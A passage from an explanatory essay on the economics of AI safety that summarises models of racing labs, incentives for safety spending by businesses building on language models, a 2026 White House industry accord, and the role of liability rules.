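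*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule might achieve, though it models how fast labs develop AI rather than when they release it. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 per cent. The labs go faster without the rule because each ignores the two-thirds of the danger from its own speed that falls on the other two, and because each hopes to win the prize for arriving first.

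These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario, then set the strength of competition so that the labs in his model would race at that speed. His reasoning about promises depends less on the exact numbers. If one lab slows, the others slow by less, and a lab that has promised to keep to a slower pace still gains by going faster. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it has no speed limit or penalties.

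Competition can lead companies to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models businesses that build products on another company's language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. A business whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can win sales from its competitors, so competition generally leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The company that supplies the model may spend too little, because it does not receive the full benefit. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents cost the business money. In the release rule's terms, competition can make companies more careful about R without making them more careful about H.

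Governments can use liability laws or fines to make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. This moves part of H into R, where it counts even for a company with a w of zero. Askell and colleagues suggest that this is the most plausible reason drug companies do not compete by making their products less and less safe, even though they also gain a great deal from getting to market first. Liability works less well for disasters too large for any company to pay for, and for these Askell and colleagues see a stronger case for safety requirements that apply before release.
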